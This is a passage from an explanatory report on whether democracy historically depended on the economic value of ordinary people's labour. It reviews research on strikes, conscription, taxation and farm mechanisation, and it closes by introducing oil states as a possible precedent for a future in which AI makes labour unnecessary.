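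Russia provides a more detailed test. In 1864 the government created elected local assemblies and decided how many seats peasants would have in each district. Dower, Finkel, Gehlbach and Nafziger (2018) compared those seats with peasant unrest before the reform. Peasants received less representation in districts where there had been more unrest. The model predicts this for people who pose a frequent threat, and it is hard to reconcile with the simpler idea that unrest wins power. But the assemblies' later spending did not follow the pattern that the commitment argument implies. Officials may just have given fewer seats to peasants they considered dangerous, which would explain the result without the commitment argument.

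England and Russia can both fit the theory, because the Swing riots were a sudden outbreak, while the Russian study measured how often peasants rose up over many years. But fitting both results makes the theory harder to refute, unless someone decides beforehand how much unrest counts as frequent.

The mathematics in Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 paper also had a flaw, and they issued a correction in 2018. Acemoglu's lectures now present the result with a middle range in which the outcome depends partly on chance. Poor people who expect to get the vote soon may put off a revolt, which tempts the elite to delay extending the vote, and sometimes the elite delays too long and a revolution follows. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), in which the researchers who studied the Russian assemblies comment on the correction, treats democratisation as a question of how much power to share,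 which is closer to what Russian officials had to decide.

If the frequency argument is right, workers whom employers need every day can press for better treatment all the time, so employers and rulers can placate them by granting it instead of sharing power. This may partly explain why English peasants did not gain the vote when labour was scarce after the Black Death.

### Elites with something to gain

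Other theories don't depend on a threat from the poor. In *Inequality and Democratic Survival* (2015), the political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels extend an argument from their 2014 book that people with new wealth want protection against the state. A group that controls the government can seize the property of everyone else, rich or poor. A manufacturer under a government of landowners may fear this more than the taxes workers would vote for. On this view, the struggle over democracy is mainly among the well-off, and the poor are largely irrelevant because they have so little to take.

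The theory can be tested because it separates two kinds of inequality that Acemoglu and Robinson treat alike. Unequal landholding is a sign of strong landlords, who pay little tax under a dictatorship and lose from democracy. Income inequality has historically accompanied the growth of industry, which creates a new business class with reason to want a share of power. Ansell and Samuels found that democracies with very unequal landholding were more likely to collapse, but that income inequality did not raise the risk. If fear of the poor were the main reason for coups, both kinds of inequality should make collapse more likely.

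These results were preliminary. Several other researchers have found that democracies with high income inequality break down more often, while others have found no overall relationship. The finding about land agrees with most of the evidence on landlords who depend on cheap labour.

Economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) offered a different reason, which could lead an elite to share power willingly even when nobody is rioting. Acemoglu's lectures summarise it this way: a broader franchise can reduce clientelism, the exchange of favours for votes, which costs the elite money. Suppose that only a hundred rich people can vote and the government has 100 to spend. It could build a sewer worth 1.5 to each of them, but a politician can win by promising nearly 2 to each of 51 voters and nothing to the other 49. The favours are worth an average of 1 across the whole elite, so most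 members would be better off with the sewer if they could not be sure of being among the 51. If a thousand people can vote, favours spread over 501 voters come to only about 0.2 each, so the politician who promises the sewer wins and the elite gains from having extended the vote.

*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* places this argument among theories in which elites widen the vote to get public projects they could not finance alone. It applies a similar idea to Britain's 1832 Reform Act, and argues that Grey's party, the Whigs, mainly wanted to constrain the executive.

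Protection from the state and better sewers are reasons to share power even when nobody needs the workers' labour, which is encouraging for a democracy in which labour has lost its value. But they are weaker reasons for giving everyone the vote. Manufacturers who want protection from landowners need seats in parliament, and a franchise limited to people with property would give them that. The sewer example requires a large electorate, but not one that includes the poor. Acemoglu and Robinson found little sign that Britain's middle classes wanted working men to vote, and some middle-class leaders openly feared that the poor would tax the rich.

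### Where the value of labour comes in

Labour's value may matter mainly because it affects how equal a society is. In *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, Boix (2023) argues that the chances of democracy have varied with the kind of worker industry needed. Early factories replaced craftsmen with unskilled workers, including women and children. The labour share in Britain fell from about 60 per cent in 1800 to 45 per cent in 1845, and full democracy was out of the question. Twentieth-century factories needed people who could read instructions and repair machines. The average yearly wage in the American car industry rose from $594 in 1904 to more than $1,600 in 1924. As workers became better off and incomes more equal, Boix argues, the rich could accept universal suffrage.

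Acemoglu and Robinson tell nearly the reverse story about Britain, in which growing inequality provoked the unrest that won the vote, and democracy then made incomes more equal. They rely on estimates in which income inequality peaks around 1871, four years after the second Reform Act. In the figures Boix uses, the share of the richest fifth peaks in 1801. Historical income data are poor enough to support either account.

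The economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav proposed a more direct link, which Acemoglu's lectures mention among the rival theories. In their account, factory owners profited from educated workers, and a wider franchise was a way to get schools built. Of all these explanations, this one depends most on labour being valuable, because an owner whose machines did not need educated workers would lose this motive.

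Democracy can also make labour more valuable. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson cite work by the economist Dani Rodrik showing that democracies tend to have higher wages and a higher labour share than other countries. In Britain, Parliament strengthened workers' legal position against employers in the decades after 1867 and later introduced minimum wages. A high labour share in a democracy may therefore be partly a result of people having the vote, rather than the reason they have it.

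## Did strikers, soldiers and taxpayers win democracy because they were needed?

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor win the vote by threatening to seize property, which they could do even if nobody wanted their work. Strikers instead threaten to withhold work that their employers need. Conscripts who will not fight and merchants who hide their money from the tax collector withhold what the state needs. If refusals like these won the vote, people whose work became worthless would lose one of the means their ancestors used to win it.

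### Stopping the factories

The sociologist Adaner Usmani argued that strikes helped win democracy in an article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, summarised in Marxist Sociology Blog's *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2019). Governments depend on investment for revenue, so they defer to the people who decide whether to invest, even when nobody rich holds office. An investor can apply this pressure alone, but workers have to act together because one worker's absence has little effect.

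How easily they can do so depends on their jobs. Ten thousand peasants on scattered plots may never meet, and if they stop farming they will probably go hungry before the government gives way. The same number of railway workers see one another every day, and when they stop work, factories along the line run out of materials.

Usmani measured this capacity for disruption by the share of working-age people with jobs in manufacturing, mining, construction or transport, where unions have historically been strongest. In data from dozens of countries over much of the modern period, democracy improved as that share grew, other things being equal, and a strong landlord class held it back. Usmani also found some evidence that education, democratic neighbours and even inequality favour democracy, but workers' capacity for disruption and landlords' power explained its rise most consistently.

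Acemoglu and Robinson argue that people who pose a constant threat may get welfare payments instead of the vote. Imperial Germany fits their argument, but Usmani's broader pattern is hard to reconcile with it, because it suggests that a steady ability to disrupt the economy usually brought more democracy. However, Usmani's measure records where people worked, not whether they went on strike. Countries with many factory workers also tend to have more towns, schools and newspapers, which might help explain the pattern.

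*Industrialization and Democracy* (2021) measures industrialization by manufacturing jobs alone, in 145 countries from 1845 to 2015. All the highly developed countries of the West and East Asia became democratic when about 25 per cent of their workers were in manufacturing, and almost no other country has reached that level without eventually becoming a well-functioning democracy. The link between manufacturing jobs and democracy remains after adjusting for income, inequality, lasting differences between countries and changes that affected all countries at once. The delay can be long, though. Czechoslovakia and East Germany were heavily industrial for decades under communist rule before their governments fell in 1989.

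### Which protesters succeeded

Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *Who Revolts?*, recorded which social groups dominated opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006. Democracy followed more often when industrial workers or the urban middle classes led a movement than when other groups did or when there was no mass movement. The result for workers held up when the researchers tested other explanations, but the evidence for the middle classes was mixed. For both groups, democracy followed more often in urban societies and in recent decades. In *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), the same researchers add that peasant-led movements rarely brought democratic reform.

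Peasants may want democracy as much as workers do and still lack the power to get it. Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen, in *The Pillars of Protest*, point out that many peasants grow food mainly for themselves, so a regime loses little if they stop working. But industrial workers' movements are also more often peaceful. Of the movements dominated by industrial workers, 69 per cent were non-violent, compared with 25 per cent of those led by peasants. Peaceful protests are safer to join, and soldiers find it harder to fire on them. Some of the workers' success may therefore come from their methods rather than the value of their work.

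Student movements help to separate these explanations. A student strike does little economic damage, at least in the short run, yet Dahlum found that student movements were more likely than others to succeed, apparently because they were more often peaceful. The figures below cover campaigns from 1946 to 2019 in which each group took part, whether or not it led them.

| Group taking part | Campaigns that were non-violent | Campaigns with a democratic ideology |
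|---|---|---|
| Students | 82% | 52% |
| Workers | 78% | 44% |
| Peasants | 57% | 30% |
| Military personnel | 48% | 32% |

If students can help bring down a dictatorship, people can have political power even when nobody needs their work. This is the most hopeful finding here for a society where labour has lost its value, but it may hold only in some periods. Dahl and colleagues describe a later analysis that found a clear effect of non-violent protest on democracy only between 1980 and 2010.

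Protesters also depend heavily on what soldiers do. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan reported that non-violent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed if they caused large-scale defections in the security forces. Some of those soldiers were probably deserting a regime that was already losing, so the figure overstates the effect of defection.

According to Zhang (2026), in *The State and Its Workers*, millions of workers and working-class residents joined China's 1989 democracy movement, though most accounts focus on students and intellectuals. Many workers first joined out of sympathy for students on hunger strike, then began to demand an end to the bureaucratic management of their enterprises. The government sent in the army, which crushed the movement, even though China's factories needed those workers before and after the crackdown.

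### Workers and employers who prefer the ruler they have

People with leverage do not always use it to demand democracy. In *Contingent Democrats* (2000), the political scientist Eva Bellin argues that both labour and capital support democracy only under certain conditions, especially in countries that industrialised late. A group's support depends in large part on how much it relies on the state, whether it has privileges that other people lack, and how much it fears the poor.

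Suppose steelworkers earn 100 because a dictator keeps out foreign steel, while farm labourers earn 30. The farm labourers are the majority, and an elected government might let in cheap steel to make ploughs cheaper for them. If that would cut a steelworker's pay to 60, the steelworkers have a reason to defend the dictator, and they are valuable allies because they can halt the country's steel production. The owner of the steelworks depends on the same protection and may also worry that poor voters would tax the business.

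These loyalties can change. Bellin expects international economic integration to alter them, since a firm that sells abroad may need a ruler's protection less. In South Africa, boycotts cost businesses so much that some of the economic elite pressed for the negotiations that ended apartheid. Strikes in South Africa and Brazil had also helped build the organisations that challenged their governments.

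Bellin's argument explains why strong unions and dictatorship can coexist, but it makes predictions harder, because one has to know whether workers would gain from an election as well as whether they can stop the economy. Baccaro, Benassi and Meardi (2019) note in *Theoretical and empirical links between trade unions and democracy* that labour's role in many transitions was ambiguous or not apparent.

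### The vote as payment for fighting

Many countries extended the franchise during or soon after major wars. In *War and endogenous democracy*, Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) offer an explanation based on soldiers' ability to withhold effort. A government can conscript men, but it is much harder to make them fight well. A mass army is effective only if its conscripts make an effort, and for that they need something to gain.

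Suppose a poor man has an income of 10 and would still have 10 if a foreign power conquered his country. He has no material reason to risk his life. If he could vote, taxes on the rich might raise his income to 15, and he would lose 5 if the enemy won and abolished elections. A rich man with 500, who would lose everything in a defeat, might accept a tax of 100 in return for an army that fights. He could promise the soldiers money instead, but after the victory he would no longer need them and might not pay. Giving them the vote makes the promise easier to believe, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory.

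The political scientist Margaret Levi observed that the franchise often widened as armies grew and governments abolished the exemptions that had let privileged men avoid conscription. Britain's 1918 reform fits this pattern. About four in ten men could not vote before it. The reform gave the vote to nearly all men aged 21 or over, and to men aged 19 or over who had served in the war, but took it away from many conscientious objectors for five years. It also gave the vote to millions of women over 30. Women had not been conscripted, although many had worked in munitions factories.

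Prussia is a difficult case for the theory. It had conscripted its men since 1814, yet in 1849 it adopted the unequal three-class franchise and kept it for almost seventy years. In April 1917, the Kaiser promised to reform it once the First World War ended. The Prussian parliament was still resisting the reform when revolution ended the monarchy in November 1918. The promise suggests he thought soldiers cared about the vote, but Prussia had raised effective armies for generations without giving its soldiers an equal vote. Patriotism and military discipline can evidently replace political rights, at least for a long time.

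Black Americans fought in both world wars, and many returned to Southern states that still kept them from voting. French women worked in war industries from 1914 to 1918 but did not get the vote until 1944. Governments needed all these people in wartime, but most of them would have faced severe punishment or public disgrace if they had refused to help.

### Railways, missiles and the end of the mass army

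Rulers did not always have a use for millions of soldiers. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) argue that railways made such armies possible. An army on foot soon uses up the food in the surrounding countryside, whereas trains can bring men and supplies from the whole country. Late in the twentieth century, missiles and other weapons that could deliver explosives accurately from far away made huge armies less useful.

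The version published in 2014 supports this account with data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. It finds little evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point in the number of people that states mobilised. Ticchi and Vindigni date mass armies from that revolution, but their theory does not depend on the date. The railway age arguably suits it better, because most western European countries extended the vote to working men in that period.

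But factories and unions also spread in those decades. An elite that gave way in 1918 may have feared strikers as much as it valued soldiers. It may also have feared revolution, a fear the Russian Revolution had just made more vivid. The dates alone are not enough to distinguish these motives.

Governments did not withdraw the vote when they stopped needing conscripts, which suggests that it was not only a reward for military service. During the Vietnam War, Americans argued that a man old enough to be drafted was old enough to vote, and in 1971 a constitutional amendment lowered the voting age from 21 to 18. The draft ended two years later, but the voting age has stayed at 18.

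Several things could explain why democracy outlived the mass army. Once people have the vote, they can use it against any politician who proposes to take it away, and parties come to rely on their support. These protections failed in Louisiana, where planters had much to gain from controlling Black workers and were willing to use fraud and violence. The end of conscription gave American elites no comparable reason to disenfranchise former soldiers.

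Another reason is that governments still needed the same people for other purposes. Former conscripts went on working and paying taxes, and could still strike. The end of the mass army is therefore encouraging evidence that democracy can survive losing one of its supports, but it does not show what happens when nearly all of them disappear together. The evidence also covers a short period, since the United States has had an all-volunteer army for only a little over fifty years.

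### Taxpayers who can hide their money

A ruler who needs revenue may have to bargain for it. Bates and Lien (1985) argue in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* that governments may defer to citizens' wishes on policy to make them more willing to pay tax. Citizens whose assets are easy to move can expect a better bargain.

Suppose a king wants to fight a war that both his farmers and his merchants oppose. He can collect 200 from the farmers whatever he does, because they cannot hide their land. The merchants will pay 200 if he gives up the war but only 80 if he fights it, because they will send the rest of their goods abroad. Giving up the war brings him another 120, so he will give it up unless the war is worth more than that to him. The farmers pay as much as the merchants in peacetime and more in wartime, but the king has no reason to consult them.

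This theory explains parliaments better than it explains universal suffrage. The king needs an assembly of merchants, and he might get less revenue if farmers joined it and voted to spend the merchants' money. In the working-paper version, Bates and Lien say that a need for revenue can let particular parts of the private sector gain control of public policy, and they present their argument as an insight into both the origins and limits of democracy.

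The same reasoning applies to wages. Modern governments collect large sums from employees, but in many countries the employer deducts the tax before paying the worker. Employees can hardly hide this income, so their power to withhold tax is mostly the power to strike, and they would lose it if they lost their wages. Although the state needs their money, most employees therefore have less bargaining power as taxpayers than a company that can move its profits abroad.

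### Schools for factory workers

Employers can also need workers' skills. In Oded Galor and Omer Moav's theory, industrial machinery became more profitable when the people who ran it could read and calculate. No single factory owner wanted to pay for a worker's education, since the worker could then leave for a competitor. Owners as a group could gain from public schools, even if they paid taxes for them. Landowners gained much less, and educated farm workers might leave for the towns. Industrialists might therefore accept a wider franchise to outvote the landowners and get schools built.

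Galor and Moav found that members of the British Parliament from counties whose industries used more skilled labour were more likely to vote for the Education Act of 1902. This is good evidence that a need for skills helped to build schools, but weaker evidence about the franchise, because most British men could already vote by 1902.

The earlier Education Act of 1870 came three years after the second Reform Act, the order the theory predicts, but fear of uneducated voters may explain the timing equally well. Robert Lowe, a politician who had opposed the reform, argued that Parliament had better see that working men learned to read, since they were now going to be Britain's masters. Rulers could also want schools without wanting democracy. Prussia made schooling compulsory in 1763, before it had many factories, and this did not lead its kings to share power.

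Education may still help democracy by producing people who can organise and argue for it. In *Intellectuals and Democratization, 1905–1912 and 1989–1996*, Kurzman and Leahey (2004) found that countries with a higher proportion of university-educated adults made larger gains on two measures of democracy between 1989 and 1996. They also found historical evidence that intellectuals were important in the democratic revolutions before the First World War. Unlike a skilled mechanic, an intellectual who edits a newspaper or leads a protest can have political influence without being useful to an industrialist. A society could keep educating people for this reason after their skills had lost their market value, but it would have to pay for the schools without expecting a profit.

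### Democracies that began without strong labour

India is the largest exception to the idea that democracy has to be won by industrial workers. It held its first general election under universal suffrage in 1951 and 1952, when most Indians lived off farming and fewer than one in five could read. Botswana was also poor and rural at independence in 1966, and has held regular elections ever since. In 2024 its governing party lost for the first time and gave up power peacefully. Neither country had enough factory workers to force the elite to share power, although India's independence movement had mobilised huge numbers of people.

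Foreign armies imposed democracy on Japan and West Germany after the Second World War. This is weaker evidence against the argument about labour than it seems, because both countries were already industrial and had held competitive elections before their dictatorships. The occupation of Japan also gave unions legal protection and broke up the landlords' estates, which changed the two conditions that Usmani considers most important.

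Countries that became democratic later could copy institutions that already worked elsewhere, and rich democracies sometimes rewarded them for it. So strong labour movements may have mattered less to them than to the first democracies. In the newsletter Democracy and Autocracy, Huber and Stephens describe their study of workers and landlords as "very much a book about democracy in the industrial age".

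Protest did not reliably bring reform even in the early democracies. Aidt and colleagues quote a sceptic who notes that in most cases some large demonstrations had no obvious result. So the need for people's work seems to have made democracy more likely in many countries without being necessary or sufficient for it.

### Keeping democracy after the factories close

The conditions that create democracy may differ from those that preserve it. Adam Przeworski and colleagues (2000) found strong evidence that higher incomes keep democracies from collapsing, but none that economic development makes dictatorships democratic. If they are right, a rich country that already has elections is much safer than a poor one trying to introduce them, and wealth produced by machines might protect democracy just as well as wealth produced by people does. But in the rich countries they studied, most people earned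 their living from work, so high income always came with valuable labour.

How people won democracy may also affect how long it lasts. In *Mass Mobilization and the Durability of New Democracies*, Kadivar (2018) found that longer mass campaigns tended to produce more durable democracies, after testing the older view that mass movements rarely create lasting ones. A long campaign forces people to build organisations, which can later resist a government that tries to avoid elections. Unions have often been among the strongest of these organisations, though churches and parties can play a similar role.

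Tunisia shows that unions can help to establish democracy and still fail to save it. Dahlum and colleagues contrasted the country's broad movement of 2011, which included organised labour, with Egypt's narrower one, which middle-class professionals dominated. Egypt's army took power in 2013, while Tunisia stayed democratic and a group that included its main union federation won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2015. But in 2021 Tunisia's president suspended parliament and began to rule by decree.

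The evidence from older democracies is more reassuring. CIPE's *Is Deindustrialization a Threat to Democracy?* reports that manufacturing once employed about 27 per cent of American workers and now employs less than 10 per cent, and that other Western countries followed a similar path. These countries continued to hold elections as factory jobs declined. The economist Dani Rodrik is more worried about developing countries, which are losing factory jobs while they are still poor. China seems never to have had more than about 15 per cent of its people in manufacturing, whereas rich countries became democratic at 25 per cent.

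In *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, Acemoglu links the recent troubles of Western democracies partly to changes in work. According to MIT's *Retooling to help democracy revive*, American middle-class incomes grew by 2.5 per cent a year in the three decades after the Second World War, until offshoring and then computers changed the labour market. These troubles came even though most people who would once have worked in factories found other jobs, often in services, where employers still needed them.

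## What happened to democracy when machines replaced farm workers?

Rich countries lost their factory jobs gradually, but machines could replace farm workers within a decade. California's growers had 25 mechanical tomato harvesters in 1961. By 1967 they had 1,000, which harvested about 80 per cent of the state's tomato acreage. In Malaysia nobody harvested rice by machine in 1970, but by 1980 machines harvested over 80 per cent of it. Samuels and Thomson, who report these figures, add that wherever such machines spread, wages for unskilled farm work fell quickly and jobs became scarce.

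Farm workers therefore lost most of their leverage over landowners, yet Samuels and Thomson found that countries tended to become more democratic as they mechanised. They attribute this to what happened to the landowners.

### Why a landowner with tractors might accept elections

A farm owner who has replaced two hundred pickers with one machine and a few drivers no longer needs a government that keeps pickers poorly paid and dependent. Samuels and Thomson stress that the owner may not value political equality any more than before.

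They don't expect landowners to campaign for democracy either. But if the urban middle class wants elections and landowners stop opposing them, elections become more likely, even though the middle class is no stronger and farm workers may be much weaker. In Malaysia, landowners who had mechanised stopped giving workers a midday meal, dropped the end-of-harvest feast and pushed tenants off the land.

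Mechanisation does not remove landowners' other fear, land reform. Samuels and Thomson found almost no correlation (−0.07) between growth in tractors and changes in land inequality, so landowners who mechanised generally had as much land to lose as before. Samuels and Thomson think such owners can protect property and influence policy more easily under a democracy than under a dictator.

They also expect mechanised farms to need fewer workers, but skilled ones, which would give landowners a reason to support schools and other public services. That reason would disappear if machines could drive and repair themselves.

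### What the tractor figures show

Samuels and Thomson measured mechanisation as the logarithm of the number of tractors per hectare of arable land in each country, so going from one tractor to ten counts as much as going from ten to a hundred. Their figures run from 1930 to 2009, but most are from 1960 to 2000. They compared democracy scores with this measure five years earlier, to reduce the risk that democracy was causing mechanisation rather than the reverse. They also used country fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself at other times, so lasting differences such as climate or colonial history cannot produce the result.

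In the simplest comparison, one standard deviation more tractors was associated with 0.44 of a standard deviation more democracy, or 16 points on the 0-to-100 version of the Polity index. According to the summary statistics in Samuels and Thomson's appendix, one standard deviation is roughly a tenfold increase in tractors, for example from one per 190 hectares to one per 19.

| What the comparison allows for | Link with Polity | Link with V-Dem's electoral index |
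|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between countries | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Also income and the number of democracies in the region | about 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Also changes common to all countries in a given year | 0.22 | 0.12, too uncertain to tell from zero |

The link with Polity falls by about 40 per cent once the model includes income and regional democracy, mostly because of regional democracy. The last row matters most because it allows for worldwide changes. Tractors and elections both spread around the world in the late twentieth century, possibly for unrelated reasons. With this allowance, a tenfold increase in tractors goes with a Polity score about 8 points higher. V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which adds courts and civil liberties, gives the same uncertain estimate as its electoral index, 0.12. The evidence is therefore weakest on V-Dem, the rating that takes account of who may vote.

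A further result in the appendix raises doubts about the explanation. If tractors helped democracy by making landowners less dependent on labour, then holding that dependence constant should remove most of the link between tractors and democracy. Samuels and Thomson did this for 70 countries, using Albertus's measure of labour dependence, and the link with Polity scores fell only from 0.44 to 0.40. They take the fall as support for their argument, but about nine-tenths of the link remained. Either the measure misses much of landowners' need for workers, or tractors mostly reflect something else about a modernising country.

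Tractors are also an imperfect sign that landowners no longer need workers. An owner who ploughs a cotton field with a tractor may still need as many pickers as before. The measure leaves out land under permanent crops such as coffee, where machines took over the harvest much later. Several communist countries began to mechanise around 1960 and became democratic around 1989. They would strengthen the correlation between tractors and democracy, but landlords cannot have been the reason they became democratic, because the state or collective farms held most of their land.

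The link between farm mechanisation and democracy is clearer in some countries than in others. Samuels and Thomson hope to explain why landowners in Brazil, Colombia and Pakistan became less opposed to democracy, but they also say that South Asia, which includes Pakistan, has mechanised relatively little. In Malaysia, the share of people working in agriculture fell from 37 per cent in 1981 to about 13 per cent, but the coalition that had governed since independence stayed in power until 2018.

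Samuels and Thomson's theory does better against Albertus's explanations for the same change, which are civil conflict and land reform in neighbouring countries. When they added these to their own model, neither significantly altered the effect of labour dependence, and the link with tractors remained. They describe all this evidence as preliminary and correlational. A stronger test would need something that changed the number of tractors without affecting democracy in any other way, and they could not find anything suitable. Soil and climate, for example, don't qualify because they also affect economic growth and civil war.

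### Cotton pickers and the end of sharecropping

Alston and Ferrie (1993), in *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South*, describe an unwritten bargain on Southern cotton plantations before mechanisation. Workers gave loyal service, and the planter provided things that money could not easily buy, above all protection from violence. The bargain reduced turnover and the cost of supervision. Black workers found it worth accepting only because they had so few civil rights, which gave planters a reason to keep those rights limited.

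Many of these workers were sharecroppers, who received part of the crop at the end of the season instead of a weekly wage. A family that left in July lost most of a year's income, so sharecropping kept workers on the farm until the cotton was harvested.

International Harvester began commercial production of a mechanical cotton picker in 1948. Machines harvested 42 per cent of the South's cotton in 1960 and nearly all of it by the end of the decade. Planters replaced tenancies and sharecropping with simple wage contracts, and took back the plots where families had lived.

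Alston and Ferrie (1999) extended their argument to national politics in a book. One-party rule in the South let its members of Congress build up seniority, which gave them powerful committee posts. They had long used these posts to block federal welfare that might have freed workers from dependence on planters. Once machines had replaced farm workers, planters had little need for a dependent workforce, and Congress passed the large welfare programmes of the 1960s.

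The historian J. Morgan Kousser, reviewing the book for the Independent Institute, doubted that the machine was the main cause. Congress brought farm workers into Social Security, the federal pension system, in steps in 1950, 1954 and 1956, before most planters had mechanised. Southern politicians were also answering to more city and suburban voters. Kousser wanted direct evidence from the papers of members of Congress that mechanising the cotton harvest had changed their minds.

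The departure of workers may also have led to mechanisation. *The Second Great Emancipation* (Holley 2000) argues that workers in the Delta region of Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi left first, for better opportunities, and that machines then allowed cotton growing to continue without them. Gavin Wright likewise sees the mechanical cotton picker as a response to the labour shortage of the Second World War. If they are right, the planters' system was already failing because workers could go elsewhere, which gave them leverage.

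### Machines and the Voting Rights Act

Mickey (2015), in *Paths Out of Dixie*, describes the Southern states from the 1890s to the early 1970s as pockets of authoritarian rule inside a democracy, devoted to white supremacy and cheap farm labour. In Mickey's account, opponents of this rule ended it. The Supreme Court abolished whites-only primaries in 1944, Black activists used that ruling and pressed for more, Congress passed civil rights laws, and the national Democratic Party forced its Southern branches to admit Black members. As Samuels and Thomson acknowledge, Mickey thinks mechanisation mainly "attenuated the ferocity" of planters' resistance.

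If mechanical cotton harvesting had been decisive, Black Southerners should have regained the vote earliest in the states where machines arrived earliest. *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008) gives the dates at which machines harvested 10 and 90 per cent of each state's cotton. The table lists these dates beside registration rates from the Economic Policy Institute's *Black voter registration in selected southern states*.

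| State | 10% of cotton by machine | 90% by machine | Black registration, March 1965 | September 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | 1951 | 1967 | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Mississippi | 1953 | 1968 | 6.7% | 59.8% |
| Arkansas | 1954 | 1967 | 40.4% | 62.8% |
| Georgia | 1960 | 1969 | 27.4% | 52.6% |
| North Carolina | 1960 | 1968 | 46.8% | 51.3% |
| Tennessee | 1960 | 1969 | 69.5% | 71.7% |
| Alabama | 1961 | 1970 | 19.3% | 51.6% |
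| South Carolina | 1961 | 1969 | 37.3% | 51.2% |

Before the Voting Rights Act of August 1965, the three states that mechanised early had an average registration rate of 26 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the other five. Eight states are too few to prove much, and they differed in other ways, including the Black share of their population. But the figures don't suggest that mechanisation alone raised registration. In Mississippi the rate rose by 53 percentage points in thirty months, far too suddenly for a gradual change in farming to explain. The Act suspended literacy tests, and, according to the Justice Department's *Introduction To Federal Voting Rights Laws*, federal examiners were registering voters soon after it passed.

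Mississippi fits the theory poorly in another way. Its planters began to mechanise about eight years before South Carolina's, yet its resistance to desegregation was much more violent. When James Meredith became the first Black student at the University of Mississippi in 1962, two people died in a riot and the federal government sent 31,000 troops. A few months later, Harvey Gantt enrolled at South Carolina's Clemson College without disorder. Mickey attributes such differences to how united each state's leaders were and how well its party and government served their purposes.

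The strongest argument that the machine mattered may be that Black Southerners kept the vote after 1965. Federal power had also given them the vote after the Civil War, but the Southern states took it away while planters still depended on their labour. Since 1965, no Southern state has reduced Black registration to anything like the level of 1900. Planters who no longer needed field hands had less to gain from taking the vote away again. But federal courts and officials also oversaw Southern elections for much longer after 1965 than after the Civil War, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

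### Workers whom planters wanted to leave

Once planters no longer needed Black workers, many hoped to be rid of them. In *Moderate Southern Senators, Hunger, and Welfare in the Long 1960s*, Ballantyne (2023) explains that Southern-dominated committees let the Food Stamp Act and President Johnson's main anti-poverty bill through in 1964 because most of the benefits would go to northern cities. The benefits would encourage Black Southerners to move there just as they were threatening to win power in the plantation counties.

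Local officials kept control of food aid. Counties could give out surplus food or run a food stamp scheme, but not both, and families had to buy the stamps. A labourer with no cash income could therefore lose the free food when the county switched to stamps, and have no money to buy them. In many places, Ballantyne writes, leaders pushed Black workers to leave by denying them jobs and food. According to *The Man Don’t Need Me Anymore*, a book chapter on the plantation counties, such policies had driven hundreds of thousands of people out of the region by the mid-1960s, and their departure reduced the threat from Black voters.

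An earlier disaster for cotton had a very different effect. Starting in Texas in 1892, the boll weevil, an insect that destroys cotton, spread slowly across the South. *When Coercive Economies Fail* (Feigenbaum, Mazumder and Smith, 2020) found that counties with more weevil damage later had fewer lynchings, less Ku Klux Klan activity and higher non-white voter registration. It attributes the fall in violence to Black workers moving away, which gave planters a reason to restrain violence if they wanted to keep the workers who remained. But elections became no more competitive, and Southern members of Congress grew even less favourable to civil rights. Another study it cites found that Georgia imprisoned more Black people as the insect arrived.

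Workers could leave in both periods, but planters feared losing them in 1910, while many were relieved to see them go in 1965. Workers had therefore lost leverage, which Samuels and Thomson's argument about landowners' preferences largely leaves out. An elite that no longer needs people's labour may lose interest in controlling their work but still care a great deal about how many of them can vote.

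### Where the displaced workers went

Farm machines replaced workers in one industry while others were still hiring. Suppose a machine replaces the hundred workers on the crowded estate. A strike that would once have cost the landowner 3,000 now costs nothing. If a factory in town hires them all, and each adds 60 to its output for a wage of 40, a strike there would cost the factory's owner 2,000, so the workers keep most of their leverage.

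Mechanisation may have accompanied democracy partly because it sent people to places where they had more power. In Brazil, agriculture employed almost 30 per cent of workers in 1981 and now employs about 10 per cent. Two Brazilian scholars quoted by Samuels and Thomson wrote that cities "signified a universe of rights" to rural people. Black Southerners who moved to Chicago or Detroit could vote there, and Kousser argues that the causes Alston and Ferrie play down include the growing power of northern Black voters and white liberals. The tractor figures cannot distinguish this effect of migration from a change in landowners' preferences.

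Samuels and Thomson's argument also holds only if someone else is demanding democracy. When landlords drop their opposition, it becomes easier for a middle class, a labour movement or a national government that wants elections to get them. In the twentieth century, most of these groups depended on people who worked for a living.

Neither condition would necessarily hold under full automation, though this is an inference, because no country has mechanised everything at once. Displaced workers would find no other industry that needed them, and the teachers, engineers and factory workers who pressed for democracy elsewhere would lose their economic leverage at the same time. The owners of the machines would have as little reason as a mechanised planter to repress workers. But Mississippi's planters could reduce the number of voters they feared because those voters could find jobs in Chicago.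 If no city needed workers, people an elite wanted to be rid of would have far fewer places to go.

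## Do oil states show what happens when a government does not need its people's work?

The government of an oil state can pay its bills with little help from most of its citizens. This makes oil states a different precedent from farm machines, which took work from people who could often find another job. In the mid-1990s fuel exports were worth 46 per cent of national income in Kuwait and 34 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and pumping oil takes few workers for the money it earns. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it lives on income from a resource such as oil and hardly taxes its people.

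Some writers on AI see oil states as a preview of a world without work. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), compare AI to oil and warn that governments that get their revenue from AI will stop investing in their people. The journalist Leighton Woodhouse, in *You Will Eat The Bugs*, goes further, concluding that democracy would end. Many of the biggest oil exporters are undemocratic, but researchers disagree about how much oil is to blame.

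### How oil money can weaken demands for a vote

Rent here means income above the cost of production. If a barrel costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the rent is $60. In most oil-exporting countries, the state now takes most of the rent.

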